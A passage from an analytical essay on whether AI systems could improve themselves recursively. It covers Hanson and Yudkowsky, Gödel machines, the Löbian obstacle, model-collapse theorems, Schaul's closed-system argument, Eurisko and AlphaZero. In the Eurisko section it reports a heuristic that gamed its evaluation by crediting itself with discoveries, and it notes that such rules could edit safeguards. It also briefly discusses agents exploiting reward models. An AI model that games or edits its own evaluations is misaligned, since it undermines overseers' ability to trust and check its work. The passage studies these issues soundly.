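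In *The Age of Em* (quoted in Muehlhauser 2016), Hanson describes a small team that finds one big innovation in the design of its AI, which quickly leads to several more, until this one system is better at innovation, or at theft, than the rest of the world combined. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears* (2023), he argues that technologies rarely advance in large lumps, improve many abilities at once or stay secret for long. The scenario would need all three. Hanson puts its probability at much less than 1%, although that estimate is for a version in which the AI's goals also change radically without its owners noticing.

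He wasn't persuaded by the equation either. He replied that if recursion means changing the form of the growth equation, it is an open question which AIs would do that. It would also be hard to see how Engelbart's team could have been "not recursive enough", since a system would either have the new equation or not.

By Yudkowsky's account, Hanson has predicted that an economy with machine intelligence could double in size every month to every year, so none of this is an argument for a plateau. Hanson thinks this growth would come from many small gains that developers sell to or copy from each other, rather than from a single master improvement. He and Yudkowsky therefore disagree mainly about whether gains would spread between developers. Yudkowsky points out that China has grown faster than Australia because it can import knowledge that others have already produced, whereas chimpanzees fell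 further behind our ancestors because they couldn't import genes. He also acknowledges that open-source chess programs improved faster because their authors shared ideas, which moved him somewhat towards Hanson's position.

The disagreement matters for the non-evolutionary case because a single line of systems could reach and pass human-level intelligence if Yudkowsky is right, whereas if Hanson is right, the improvement happens across a whole industry, where selection among rival methods plays some part.

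### Starting from a weak system

Good had already considered a weaker starting point in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), which suggested that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could then probably build one with the latent intelligence of a human baby for many times the cost, and a baby Newton for slightly more. They would educate the baby Newton, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a better machine. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978. In this scenario, people do all the design work up to the baby Newton, and self-improvement starts only after that.

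Chalmers notes that a system far below human level could in principle start the loop, if it could design something better than itself. But people are the clearest example of this ability, and he says it isn't obvious that less intelligent systems could have it.

A system that can't find an improvement in the first round starts the second round unchanged, with the same problem. Yudkowsky describes this possibility as mice trying to modify mice and doing hardly better than chance. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, points out that chimpanzees will never create even a chimpanzee-level AI, no matter how long they work on it.

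Hall asks whether there is some level of ability above which a learning system can improve itself without limit. He calls this "universality", by analogy with the universal computer, which can run any program. Many AI researchers considered the idea a "bootstrap fallacy", because for fifty years every program meant to improve itself had eventually stopped improving. Hall adds that the ability to build one's equal doesn't imply the ability to build one's superior. People might build a human-level AI that could build another human-level AI, and so on forever, with no progress.

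One argument against universality is that every learner needs some built-in bias about what to expect. A strong bias makes learning fast but narrow, and the learner tends to get stuck. Hall counters that evolution didn't get stuck at single cells, and that modern humans replaced the Neanderthals, who had larger brains but whose technology had hardly changed in 100,000 years. He finds science the most impressive example, because individual scientists get stuck in their assumptions but the community tries many different biases and eventually finds one that fits. A machine as intelligent as a person could be copied to form a community, so Hall concludes that universality is possible but probably takes a community of AIs at the level of research scientists.

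This supports the non-evolutionary case less than it seems to. The number of people working in science has kept growing, so we can't tell from its record how much progress came from recursive gains and how much from extra labour. Also, trying many biases and dropping the bad ones is much like selection.

Hall also expected the first human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers, which would have delayed the loop. But programming was one of the first professional skills AI systems learned. Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, suggests that self-improvement could begin in a system that is good at writing code and poor at most other things. If there is a threshold, it may apply to one or two skills rather than to intelligence in general.

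The threshold also can't be absolute, because natural selection has no design ability and produced people anyway. Yudkowsky concludes that an improver can be very simple if it gets enough trials. He thinks a system much cleverer than natural selection, but less clever than a computer scientist, might take off if it tried enough changes, especially as it could immediately use each improvement to search for the next. Natural selection never used the intelligence of *Homo erectus* to plan mutations. But trials take time. If one guess in a million is an improvement and each test takes an hour, the first success takes about 114 years on a single machine, and the system must also be able to recognise it. A weak system could shorten the wait by running many tests in parallel and keeping the winners, but that is a form of selection, so it wouldn't count as non-evolutionary self-improvement.

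The forum post *AI self-improvement is possible* offers human childhood as a counterexample. Children learn to walk later than other animals but end up far more capable. The post takes this as a sign that children use some mental systems to build others, and so improve themselves from below adult human level. A commenter replies that babies are born with undeveloped brains because a bigger head would endanger the mother. Even if the post is right, a newborn isn't a weak starting point in the relevant sense, and it has adults to teach it.

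### Many small gains without recursion

Turchin argues that a system might not need recursion at all. He lists about 30 ways in which an AI could improve, including faster chips, more chips, better training data, tidier code and extra copies of itself. Suppose each gives only a twofold improvement and then stops. If they multiply, the total is

2³⁰ ≈ 1.07 billion

and a system that started at human level would be far beyond it. Turchin's evidence that such gains multiply comes from chess programs, where adding processors and speeding them up each bring diminishing returns, but the two effects combine by multiplication.

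The total depends heavily on the assumptions. If only ten of the improvements are independent, it drops to about a thousand. If each one stops at a factor of 1.21, like the loop with halving gains, 30 of them still give about 300. Several items on Turchin's list, such as more hardware and money, come from outside the system. He also starts from human level, so the calculation doesn't show that a weak system could get there. But it does show that proving each loop runs out wouldn't prove that the whole system does.

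Small gains also take many tests to confirm. Turchin reports a chess programmer's estimate that showing a 1% improvement takes more than 10,000 games. Halving the gain roughly quadruples the number of tests needed to detect it. A loop with shrinking improvements could therefore stop making reliable progress well before it ran out of improvements to find.

### The facts in dispute

For Chalmers and Yudkowsky, the most important unknown is how the gain from each round of self-improvement changes as systems get better, with computing power and human help held constant. Economists have tried to estimate a similar quantity, an elasticity, for research in general. But a few rounds of data can't settle what happens in the long run. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* makes the general point that whether growth explodes depends on the whole curve, and strong growth later can make up for weak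 growth now. Measurements over a limited range are still evidence, particularly if they show whether the gains are growing or shrinking and how short a round can get.

Hanson's objection depends on how quickly one developer's improvements reach the others, and on whether any single change to an AI's design has ever been worth thousands of small ones. For a system that starts weak, we don't know the minimum ability it needs to find useful changes to itself more often than chance would, at an affordable cost. Turchin's total depends on how many kinds of improvement actually multiply together when a system makes them all at once.

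## Theorems about what a closed system can gain

Nobody has measured how quickly the returns to self-improvement fall, but a few mathematical results hold however fast they fall. Most of these results concern closed systems, which receive nothing from outside after they start. Some guarantee that self-improvement works under certain conditions, and others set limits on it. People often cite both kinds as proving more than they do.

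### The Gödel machine

The purest non-evolutionary design is a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) specifies one in detail.

The machine's software has two parts. One is a problem solver that deals with the world, and it can start out bad at its job. The other searches for proofs. The machine also starts with a list of axioms describing its hardware, its own code, its surroundings, the rules of arithmetic and probability, and its goal, which is usually to get as much reward as possible over the rest of its life. A rewrite happens in four steps:

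1. The searcher runs small programs that write proofs, giving more time to shorter ones.
2. One of these programs proposes new code for some part of the machine and builds a proof about it line by line. Each line has to be an axiom or follow from earlier lines, so the program can't write down an invalid step.
3. The machine checks whether the last line has the form

   *u*(switch to the new code at time *t*) > *u*(keep the old code at time *t*)

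   where *u* is the expected total reward.
4. If it does, and time *t* hasn't passed, the new code takes over. It can replace anything in the software, including the proof searcher.

The machine discards a huge number of failed proofs, but it never builds variants of itself to see which does best, so this is directed improvement.

Schmidhuber proves that if the axioms are consistent, every rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal", meaning that making it is better than waiting for a different one. This follows because keeping the old code means continuing to search, so the value of keeping it already includes any better rewrite the machine might find later. The machine therefore won't accept a small gain that would prevent a larger one.

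This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. If the axioms describe the world wrongly, a change proved to be an improvement can make the machine worse. The theorem also holds for a machine that never finds a proof and so never changes.

The search is also extremely slow. Suppose the searcher writes its programs from ten possible instructions, and the shortest program that leads to a useful proof has 30 instructions and runs for 1,000 steps. The searcher gives that program about one part in 10³⁰ of its time, so finding the proof takes about 10³³ steps. At 10¹⁸ steps per second, that is over 30 million years. Schmidhuber answers that the machine can use a proof to replace its searcher with a faster one, whereas earlier designs of this kind were permanently slowed by factors of far more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰. But the machine still has to find the first such proof at the original speed.

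A language model could presumably guess proofs much faster than this, since AI agents have already proved hard theorems about fluid flow. But it would still need axioms to work from. Engineers can write them for a processor, but nobody has axioms that imply a new training recipe will make a neural network better at research. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) says that the practical systems inspired by the Gödel machine now rely on statistical tests instead of proofs.

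The machine also has to ignore any improvement it can't prove, and Gödel showed that some true statements have no proof. Schmidhuber isn't worried by this, because he thinks people couldn't do much without a proof either. That seems wrong, since people often adopt unproved improvements, including most advances in machine learning, after trying them and finding that they work.

### Trusting a successor

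A proof-based machine has another problem when it replaces its own reasoning. Let *T* be a consistent theory that includes arithmetic. Löb proved in 1955 that if *T* proves "if *T* proves *S*, then *S* is true", then *T* proves *S*. If *T* could prove the quoted sentence for every statement *S*, it would prove every statement, including 0 = 1. So a consistent theory that includes arithmetic can't prove that everything it proves is true.

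Suppose a machine acts only on proofs in *T* and is designing a smarter successor that will do the same. The machine can prove that the successor will take an action only if *T* proves the action is good. To conclude that the action will be good, it also needs to know that *T*'s proofs are right, and *T* can't prove that. The machine could trust a successor that used a weaker theory, but that successor would need a still weaker one for its own successor. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) credits this result to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff and calls it the Löbian obstacle.

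The obstacle can affect even rewrites that look easy to justify, such as doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher. Schmidhuber suggests it may be simple to prove this worthwhile, but the proof seems to require some trust in the machine's future proofs, because finding proofs sooner is good only if they lead to good rewrites.

One way around this is to keep part of the system fixed. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests that the second agent could be a theorem-proving assistant that isn't allowed to act, or that the machine could be barred from rewriting certain parts of its code. A machine with a fixed proof checker can use a more capable proof searcher without first proving that the searcher is reliable, because it checks each proof itself, but the checker and its axioms never improve.

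Another approach changes the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) derives the problem from three ordinary-looking rules: an agent believes what follows from its beliefs, it believes whatever is provable, and when it believes something, it believes that it does. The standard logics of knowledge and belief include these rules and become inconsistent once sentences can refer to themselves. The paper offers two logics that avoid this. A third technique, parametric polymorphism, has the agent reason about a number whose value it never learns. According to a comment on *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, such an agent can always build a successor like itself, but the post's own results are for agents that accept a good enough outcome or improve on a fallback plan, which is a weaker goal than finding the best plan.

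Perhaps the most promising approach is to give up on certainty, because Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) prove that an agent that maximises expected utility and chooses its whole plan in advance never strictly prefers a plan that involves modifying itself, as long as results depend only on its outward behaviour. But a powerful agent can't realistically plan everything in advance. For an agent that makes one decision at a time, they need to assume that if a whole plan is better, each action in it also looks at least as good by itself. They call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable", and describe their results as mathematical sketches.

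These theorems are about stability. An agent with no reason to change itself will keep any safe properties it has, but it won't improve. Much of the work on the Löbian obstacle also aims at stability. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) introduces a paper on how an AI could reason reliably about its future versions, so that an intelligence explosion would stay in line with human interests.

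The obstacle therefore makes it harder to guarantee that self-improvement is safe, but does little to prevent self-improvement. It applies only to systems that require proof, and no AI company has proved that a new model's reasoning was sound before releasing it. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* adds that proofs about the outside world depend on assumed probabilities, so they're no more reliable than statistics.

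### Yampolskiy's list

Yampolskiy includes Löb's theorem in a list of more than a dozen possible obstacles to recursive self-improvement. Some are real limits but are too high to matter here. For example, physics limits how much computation a given amount of matter can do, but human brains already work within those limits, so those limits can't keep a machine below human level. Similarly, a program that plays perfect checkers can't get better at checkers, but that doesn't stop it from getting better at other things.

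Other limits matter less in practice than in theory. Rice's theorem implies that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a property such as being intelligent. But a self-improving system only has to judge the programs it considers, and it can stick to ones it knows how to test. Programmers routinely prove facts about particular programs. In the "procrastination paradox", a system never makes a useful change because it can always prove that making the change later would be just as good. But waiting usually loses some of the benefit, and Schmidhuber gives an alternative rule under which the system makes any change that is at least as good as waiting.

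A more serious problem is deciding what counts as better. If one version is better at chess and another at poker, somebody has to decide how much each game matters. The system also needs to test for abilities above its own, a problem Yampolskiy considers unsolved. Small errors that no test detects might build up over many generations, like harmful mutations, until the system can no longer judge its successors properly. A single line of systems is especially exposed to this because it has no rival lines free of the same errors.

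Yampolskiy also gives an argument that, if valid, would prove self-improvement impossible. Suppose that a program can't solve some problem. If it rewrites itself and then solves the problem, the rewriting was part of the solution, so the program could solve the problem all along, which is a contradiction. But the argument uses "can't solve" in two senses. A four-year-old who can't read may learn to by the age of seven, and this doesn't show that she could read at four. If "can't" instead means "never will, however long it runs and whatever it learns", the argument shows only that such a program will never solve the problem, which nobody disputes.

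### Information and skill

The same confusion affects a more respectable argument, based on algorithmic complexity. The algorithmic complexity of a string of bits, written *K*(*x*), is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Take a closed program *P*, *n* bits long, that has run for *t* steps. Anyone can reproduce its current output *x* by running *P* again and stopping at step *t*, so *P* and the number *t* together are a complete description of *x*. Writing down *t* takes about log₂ *t* bits, which means that

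*K*(*x*) ≤ *n* + log₂ *t* + a few smaller terms.

The logarithm grows very slowly. A program that ran for 10³⁰ steps, or about 30,000 years at 10¹⁸ steps per second, would add only 100 bits to its length. Yampolskiy reports a similar proof by Matthew Mahoney for programs that rewrite themselves. Running the first version's process *n* times produces the *n*th version, so the program's complexity grows at most with log *n*. A million rewrites would add about 20 bits. Yampolskiy infers that a self-improving program could gain very little knowledge in practice.

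Go, whose rules fit on a page, is a good test of that inference. Suppose a program containing the rules, a learning method and a short random-number seed takes up 100 kilobytes, or 800,000 bits. It plays against itself for 10²⁴ steps and produces a network of 50 million weights, stored in 1.6 billion bits. By the bound, the network's complexity is still at most a little over 800,080 bits, because running the original program for that many steps produces it. Yet programs of this general kind started with only the rules and learned to play far better than any person.

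Even perfect play at Go has low algorithmic complexity. A program not much longer than the rules could work through every possible continuation and choose the best move. It would be far too slow to run, because Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, but algorithmic complexity ignores running time. It therefore doesn't measure what self-play adds, which is the result of a great deal of computation, stored in a form that the program can use quickly. By contrast, appending the results of a million coin flips to a Go program would almost certainly raise its complexity by nearly a million bits without improving a single move.

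So the bound limits knowledge of facts that don't follow from what the program started with. If a sealed box contains 1,000 random bits, a closed program can only guess them. It would also have to guess what people in Lisbon had for lunch, or the boiling point of a new compound if it didn't know enough physics to calculate it. Since human-level intelligence includes work in history, medicine and law, a program given only a page of rules could not reach it. But the bound doesn't stop a program from finding better algorithms, proofs or designs for AI systems, provided they have short descriptions.

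Nobody knows how short a description of a human-level learner could be. The human genome, at 750 megabytes, is a rough upper estimate, although it relies on a living cell to read it. A starting program bigger than that is probably large enough to contain such a learner. The bound might rule out much smaller programs. It applies equally to simulated evolution on a closed computer, so it gives no reason to prefer selection.

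### Training on one's own output

Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, considers a particular kind of loop, in which each model learns to imitate a mixture of real data and the previous model's output. If *P* is the distribution of real data and *Q*ₜ is what the model produces in round *t*, the next model trains on

*P*′ₜ = *α*ₜ*P* + (1 − *α*ₜ)*Q*ₜ

where *α*ₜ is the share of the training signal that comes from outside. Zenil defines this share broadly. It includes new human data, but also feedback from an environment, the results of simulations, and answers that an external verifier has checked.

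If the outside share *α* stays constant and the model can fit any mixture exactly, each round multiplies the gap between the model and the real data by 1 − *α*. With an outside share of 10%, about 90% of the gap is gone after 22 rounds.

If none of the training data comes from outside, the model tends to lose variety, because it learns from a finite sample of its own output and loses whatever the sample misses. Suppose one answer in a thousand is of some unusual kind. A sample of a thousand answers has a 37% chance of containing none of that kind, and a model that fits such a sample exactly will never produce one again. Zenil's theorem is that the model's entropy, a measure of how varied its output is, falls on average every round until little variety remains. Several models that train on each other's output have the same problem, though they may lose variety more slowly. A related result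 is that a model can't gain information about the real data by training on its own samples.

Zenil is most interested in what happens if the outside share starts out positive and gradually falls to zero. The average of the model's output then follows

*μ*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *α*ₜ)*μ*ₜ + *α*ₜ*m* + *ξ*ₜ

where *m* is the average of the real data and *ξ*ₜ is the random error from sampling and training. The term with *m* pulls the model back towards reality. As *α*ₜ falls to zero the pull disappears, and the errors pile up in a random walk. The variance of the model's average then grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

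This conclusion depends on the errors staying the same size. Sampling errors get smaller if the samples get bigger. If the second round uses four times as much data as the first, the third uses nine times as much, and so on, the total variance from sampling comes to

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … ≈ 1.64

times that of the first round, however many rounds there are and even with no outside data. The computation for all those samples has to come from somewhere, of course, and the model would only be getting worse more slowly. A vanishing outside share is therefore not quite enough to prove unlimited drift.

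The theorems also use a framework in which the best a model can do is match *P*. If *P* is human writing, a perfect model would write like the people it learned from, so a loop that aims to pass human level needs some other target, such as winning games or finding proofs.

Few real loops meet all of the theorems' assumptions. Researchers who study model collapse build loops that do, by retraining models on their own unfiltered output. Self-play in Go doesn't meet them, because the rules of the game decide who won. A model that trains only on those of its own programs that pass a test suite doesn't either, because the tests supply information from outside the model. AI companies also bring in outside information when they add human data and run experiments. Chen and colleagues find that nearly all the research they survey uses a fixed, external judge, usually an automatic one whose results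 people audit. They also find that demonstrated gains rise with the strength of the judge, which is greatest for formal proof checkers and least for models that assess their own work.

The closest real cases are models that grade their own answers and train on the ones they rate highly. Zenil argues that a learned judge would collapse too, and that a simple fixed test would encourage the model to exploit it. This may well be right, but the argument comes in a remark after the theorems, which don't prove it.

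Zenil's case against the singularity also assumes that a truly autonomous system's outside share would fall to zero. This confuses independence from people with independence from the world. A system that ran its own chemistry experiments might need no human help, yet every result would count as outside signal under Zenil's own definition. The theorems rule out improvement by pure self-imitation, but most people who expect an intelligence explosion don't expect it to happen that way.

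### Schaul's conditions

Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, reaches a much more optimistic conclusion about closed systems. Schaul, a researcher at Google DeepMind, imagines an agent inside a system with no inputs or outputs. An observer outside measures how well the agent performs but can't send anything back in. The agent can master any ability the observer wants, Schaul argues, if three conditions hold:

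- It gets informative feedback that agrees with the observer's measure, and goes on agreeing as the agent changes.
- Its experience covers everything the observer cares about. Since the agent produces its own data, it has to keep exploring and avoid narrowing down.
- It has enough memory and computing power.

Schaul's main example is a mathematical agent in a closed system with a proof checker, a list of theorems and conjectures, and an initially empty list of lemmas. The agent earns a point for each new proof that the checker accepts. It can make later proofs easier by adding useful lemmas to the lemma list. In Schaul's thought experiment, it eventually proves the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers.

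Zenil would not count this system as closed, because the checker's verdicts don't depend on what the agent believes. Schaul puts the checker inside the system, while Zenil counts it as an outside signal, so they could agree about what would happen and still disagree about whether the system is closed. The complexity bound is no objection either, because a short program that lists every possible proof in order of length and checks each one will eventually find a proof of any theorem that has one. The lemmas matter because they might let the system find a proof in a practical amount of time.

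Schaul admits that mathematics avoids most of the difficulty with feedback. For language in general, none of the usual training signals is good enough. Predicting the next word can't take a model beyond its data, and human preferences come from outside the system. A reward model trained on those preferences can be part of the system, but the agent may learn to exploit it. Nothing in the system would correct this, because the agent learns to follow the feedback whether or not it is right.

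The proposed solution is for the agent to play many narrow "language games", such as debates or negotiations, each with its own scoring rule. A critic then only has to decide which games are worth playing, which it can do after seeing the results. This is easier than grading every sentence, but the critic still has to agree with the observer, so some of the original problem remains.

Schaul's paper is a position paper with no theorem, and its conditions come close to assuming the conclusion, since an agent with the right feedback, the right experience and enough computing power would be expected to learn. The conditions are still a useful checklist for working out why a particular loop stopped. They are less helpful for a system that starts out weak because, as Schaul notes, the easiest way to get broad coverage is to begin with a model trained on the internet.

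### The introspection threshold

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang instead argue that present loops stop because the systems can't examine themselves well enough. They start from von Neumann's claim that machines that build other machines degenerate below some critical size. His self-reproducing machine needed a description of itself on a tape, which it could both follow as instructions and copy for its offspring.

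A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene extends this to software. For any computable way of transforming programs, there is a program that behaves exactly like its transformed version. A program can therefore obtain its complete source code and do anything computable with it, without needing endlessly nested descriptions of itself. Zhang and colleagues use the theorem to construct a program that simulates itself, evaluates changes and rewrites its own code. They prove that no general procedure can decide whether a change is an improvement. They also prove that, under a suitable definition, their program is equivalent to a Gödel machine and has the same optimality guarantee.

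The threshold is a hypothesis. Zhang and colleagues suggest that language models need something similar before they can keep improving without help, and that current models have only "quasi-introspection", meaning partial access to their own workings. They say this is a judgement about today's designs and doesn't follow from Kleene's theorem alone. They have no way to measure how far a model is from the threshold.

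Yampolskiy's "Munchausen obstacle", that a system can't understand itself well enough to improve itself, would put the threshold permanently out of reach. A squirrel can't understand its own brain, and a system that gets more complex as it improves might have more and more trouble understanding itself. A complete model of itself would also use up all its memory. But a system can study one part of itself at a time, or run its successor on a second computer and see how well it does.

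Complete introspection also can't be necessary for improvement in general, because gradient training improves networks that nobody understands, and natural selection works without a description of anything. Access to its own code is not enough for a system to improve itself. A program a few lines long can print its own source code without being able to improve it. If there is a threshold, it probably concerns how well a system can predict the effects of a change, which experiments could measure.

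### Proofs and assumptions

| Result | Status | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Every rewrite by a Gödel machine is better than waiting | Proved | Consistent axioms. To be useful, they must also be true and lead to proofs in a reasonable time |
| A consistent theory can't prove that all its own proofs are right | Proved | Blocks only systems that insist on such a proof |
| A closed program's output has little more complexity than the program | Proved | Nothing enters after the start. Running time doesn't count |
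| A model trained on its own output loses variety (Zenil) | Proved for an idealised model | Exact fitting of finite, unfiltered samples |
| A closed system can master any ability (Schaul) | Argued informally | A judge that stays reliable, broad experience and enough computing power |
| Language models need introspection to keep improving (Zhang and colleagues) | Hypothesis | An analogy between language models and programs that contain their own description |

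Chalmers and Yudkowsky needed to know how much the gains change from one round to the next, and none of these results gives that quantity. A loop could satisfy every theorem here and reach human level in a month or in a billion years. The theorems also don't favour evolution over directed improvement, with the partial exception of the Löbian obstacle, which natural selection avoids because it doesn't rely on proofs. Experiments are needed to find out how far a program can get from a few rules in a practical amount of time, and some of the oldest ones used programs that started with very little.

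## Programs that started from little: Eurisko and AlphaZero

In the mid-1970s Douglas Lenat, a doctoral student at Stanford, wrote a program called AM, for Automated Mathematician. It started with 115 concepts from set theory, such as equality and union, and 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for inventing new concepts. It was not given a target to reach. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports that AM got from sets to the natural numbers, then to addition, multiplication and primes.

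*Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) explains some of the steps AM took. One heuristic was to name the overlap between two concepts when some but not all examples of one are also examples of the other. Some of the factorisations AM had collected were pairs, and from those it built the concept of prime numbers. Another heuristic was to restrict an operation to an interesting subset of its inputs. When AM restricted addition to primes, it got the even numbers, at least in the cases it tried, so it proposed Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes.

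After AM had made about 200 discoveries, the share of its new concepts that were any good fell from 62.5% to under 10%, and it started defining things like numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat suspected that heuristics written for sets worked poorly for numbers. He added some new ones by hand, which helped slightly. The obvious next step was a program that could write its own heuristics.

### Rules that alter rules

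Lenat began Eurisko in 1976. It stores each concept as a record with named slots, including one for the concept's worth, from 0 to 1,000. Heuristics are records of the same kind, so a heuristic can work on other heuristics as easily as on numbers.

Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes one such episode. A heuristic called H12 had succeeded many times, so Eurisko applied another heuristic, which was to try generalising anything with a record like that. It replaced an AND in H12's conditions with an OR. Eurisko considered the new version much more often than the original, but it was useful no more often, so Eurisko deleted it. Eurisko then wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, gave each some chance of being followed, and recorded how they performed. One of the rules that survived was never to replace AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions.

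The program thus learned something about how to change itself, which recursion requires, but it didn't learn much. In about 500 hours on elementary mathematics, Eurisko considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 of them interesting, of which 11 were valuable heuristics and seven were useful new types of slot. None of the heuristics was both powerful and specific to sets or numbers. Lenat had also stored Eurisko's control code as concepts so that the program could modify it, but every modification produced a bug.

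Another early heuristic, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999. Lenat's group was excited until they saw that H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a valuable new conjecture appeared. The heuristics could have altered any safeguard the group added to the code, so the group finally put a small part of the program where Eurisko couldn't change it. An evaluation is not much use if the system being evaluated can edit it, and in Eurisko a few simple rules did so with no understanding of what they were doing.

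### The fleet tournaments

Eurisko's best-known success was in Traveller, a war game in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. The rules filled more than a hundred pages. A ship had about 50 adjustable features and a fleet could have up to 100 ships, so there were far too many possible fleets to search exhaustively.

Lenat added 146 concepts by hand to describe the game and gave Eurisko a starting fleet of twenty large ships, similar to those most human players would bring. Eurisko altered the design, simulated a battle between the old and new fleets, and looked for a general rule that would have favoured the winner. The first alterations were random, but later ones followed the rules it had extracted, such as "more ships are better". According to Johnson, Eurisko simulated about 10,000 battles in total.

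The fleet Eurisko produced for the 1981 tournament had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. In a typical battle the opponent destroyed 50 of them and lost 19 of its own 20. The fleet also included a tiny unarmed ship that almost nothing could hit. Eurisko had found this design by accident, when an opponent could not destroy a lifeboat in an otherwise terrible fleet. Lenat won, though he had never played the game before. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and he won again with a fleet of fast ships that had no armour. Johnson reports that the organisers then told him they would discontinue the tournament if he won a third time.

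Eurisko won again in 1982, although Lenat told Johnson that the final rules came out only a week or so beforehand, which in the first year would have been too little time for it to settle on a fleet. It still had general heuristics from 1981, including one that the best choice is usually nearly, but not quite, the most extreme one available. If those heuristics made the difference, Eurisko's earlier work let it reach a comparable result with less effort, which is close to the definition of recursive gain. But Lenat also had another year of experience, and nobody reran the 1982 search without the old heuristics, so we can't tell whether Eurisko or Lenat had improved. Even if the heuristics made Eurisko better at designing fleets, that doesn't show it had become better at finding heuristics.

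Eurisko had a lot of outside input from Lenat, who understood the aim and acted as a second judge. Each morning he read through the night's results, deleted heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded ones he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%, and said that neither could have won alone. The forum post *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win* suggests that even 40% may be too generous, because Lenat was promoting Eurisko, and describes the program as a tool for tedious calculations. That probably understates its contribution, since by Lenat's account all the strange designs came from the program.

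Eurisko also isn't a clear case of non-evolutionary improvement. Lenat called the fleet search "heuristically-guided evolution", and the heuristics formed a population in which those with higher measured worth survived and were used to make variants. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, Eurisko is best classed as evolutionary, with well-informed mutations. Lenat found some evidence that informed mutations work better than random ones. In a simulation of animals competing and reproducing, evolution made almost no progress with random mutations but progressed rapidly when heuristics guided them. One offspring produced with heuristics had thicker fur, whiter fur, more fat and smaller ears all at once. Lenat gives no figures for how much faster evolution was with heuristics.

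### Three explanations of the stall

Eurisko never reached runaway self-improvement, and Lenat moved on to another project in 1984. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, published that year, Lenat and Brown blamed the way the programs represented ideas. AM stored each mathematical concept as a short piece of code in the programming language Lisp. The test for a set of sets, for example, checked that something was a set and that all its members were sets. Changing "set" to "list" gave the test for a list of lists, which is also a sensible concept. Lisp is closely related to mathematics, so small random-looking changes to the code often produced meaningful mathematics. Lenat admitted that this makes AM's success look more like a fluke.

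Heuristics had no such relationship with Lisp. Many took up more than a page of code, and changing a line or two almost always produced rubbish. To fix this, Lenat broke the code into many small slots, each with a known purpose. As the average piece shrank from 60 lines to three, the changes started to work again. But this took six years and Lenat did much of it himself, so the system got better at improving itself mainly because he kept redesigning it.

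Haase, who partly rebuilt both programs, found a different fault. The step from sets to numbers depended on a rule that AM used exactly once. The rule looked for certain patterns in lists, but its output contained none of them, so it could never work on its own output. Lenat, rather than AM, also recognised the result and named it "Numbers". Haase concluded that a discovery program can keep going only if it can use its products as raw material. Without that ability, a program may plateau even when returns aren't diminishing, because it has no way to look for the discoveries that remain.

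Lenat (1989), in *When Will Machines Learn?*, gave yet another explanation: Eurisko knew too little. People learn new things mostly at the edge of what they already know, and Eurisko knew a tiny fraction of what a six-year-old does. Lenat's new project, Cyc, therefore had people enter common knowledge by hand. It had about half a million entries by 1989, and he expected it to be able to learn mostly by itself from online text by the end of 1994, but that didn't happen. When machines did learn from online text on a large scale, they were neural networks that started without any hand-written facts.

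Nobody ran the experiments that would show which explanation is right. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a success as a demonstration but a failure of method because those experiments were missing. According to an abstract from the University of Edinburgh, very little later work built on AM, whose behaviour proved hard to replicate or extend. A loop that works only with its author's help is weak evidence for or against loops in general.

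### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. It had learned partly from records of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, had none. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, gave it the rules, the fact that a Go board looks the same when rotated or reflected, and a neural network with random weights. It then repeated this loop:

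1. The network takes a position and produces a probability *P* for each possible move, along with a forecast *v* of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.
2. A search explores 1,600 lines of play from that position. At each step it follows the move with the highest value of

   *Q* + *cP*√*N* / (1 + *n*)

   where *Q* is the average result the search has seen after that move, *N* counts its visits to the position, *n* counts its visits to the move, and *c* is a constant. The first term favours moves that have gone well, and the second favours moves that the network rates highly but the search has barely tried.
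3. The program chooses its move according to how often the search visited each one. It plays both sides to the end, and the rules decide the result *z*.
4. Gradient training adjusts the network to reduce

   (*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *P*

   where *π* is each move's share of the visits. There is also a small penalty on large weights.

The search plays better than the network alone because it looks ahead, and the network learns to imitate the search. Suppose the network gives a strong move a probability of 10%, but the search gives it 800 of its 1,600 visits. Training then pushes the 10% towards 50%. The next search starts from this better first guess, so it can use its visits to examine other positions.

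Even at the end of training, the search played much better than the network alone, so the network still had better moves to learn from. The finished network was rated 3,055 when it played its first choice without searching, and 5,185 with the search. On the Elo scale, a gap of 2,130 points means winning about 200,000 games for each loss.

*A General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm that Masters Chess, Shogi, and Go through Self-Play* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) describes AlphaZero, which applied nearly the same loop to three games, with a separate network for each.

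| Run | Games against itself | Training time | Match result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, first run | 4.9 million | 3 days | Beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol 100–0 |
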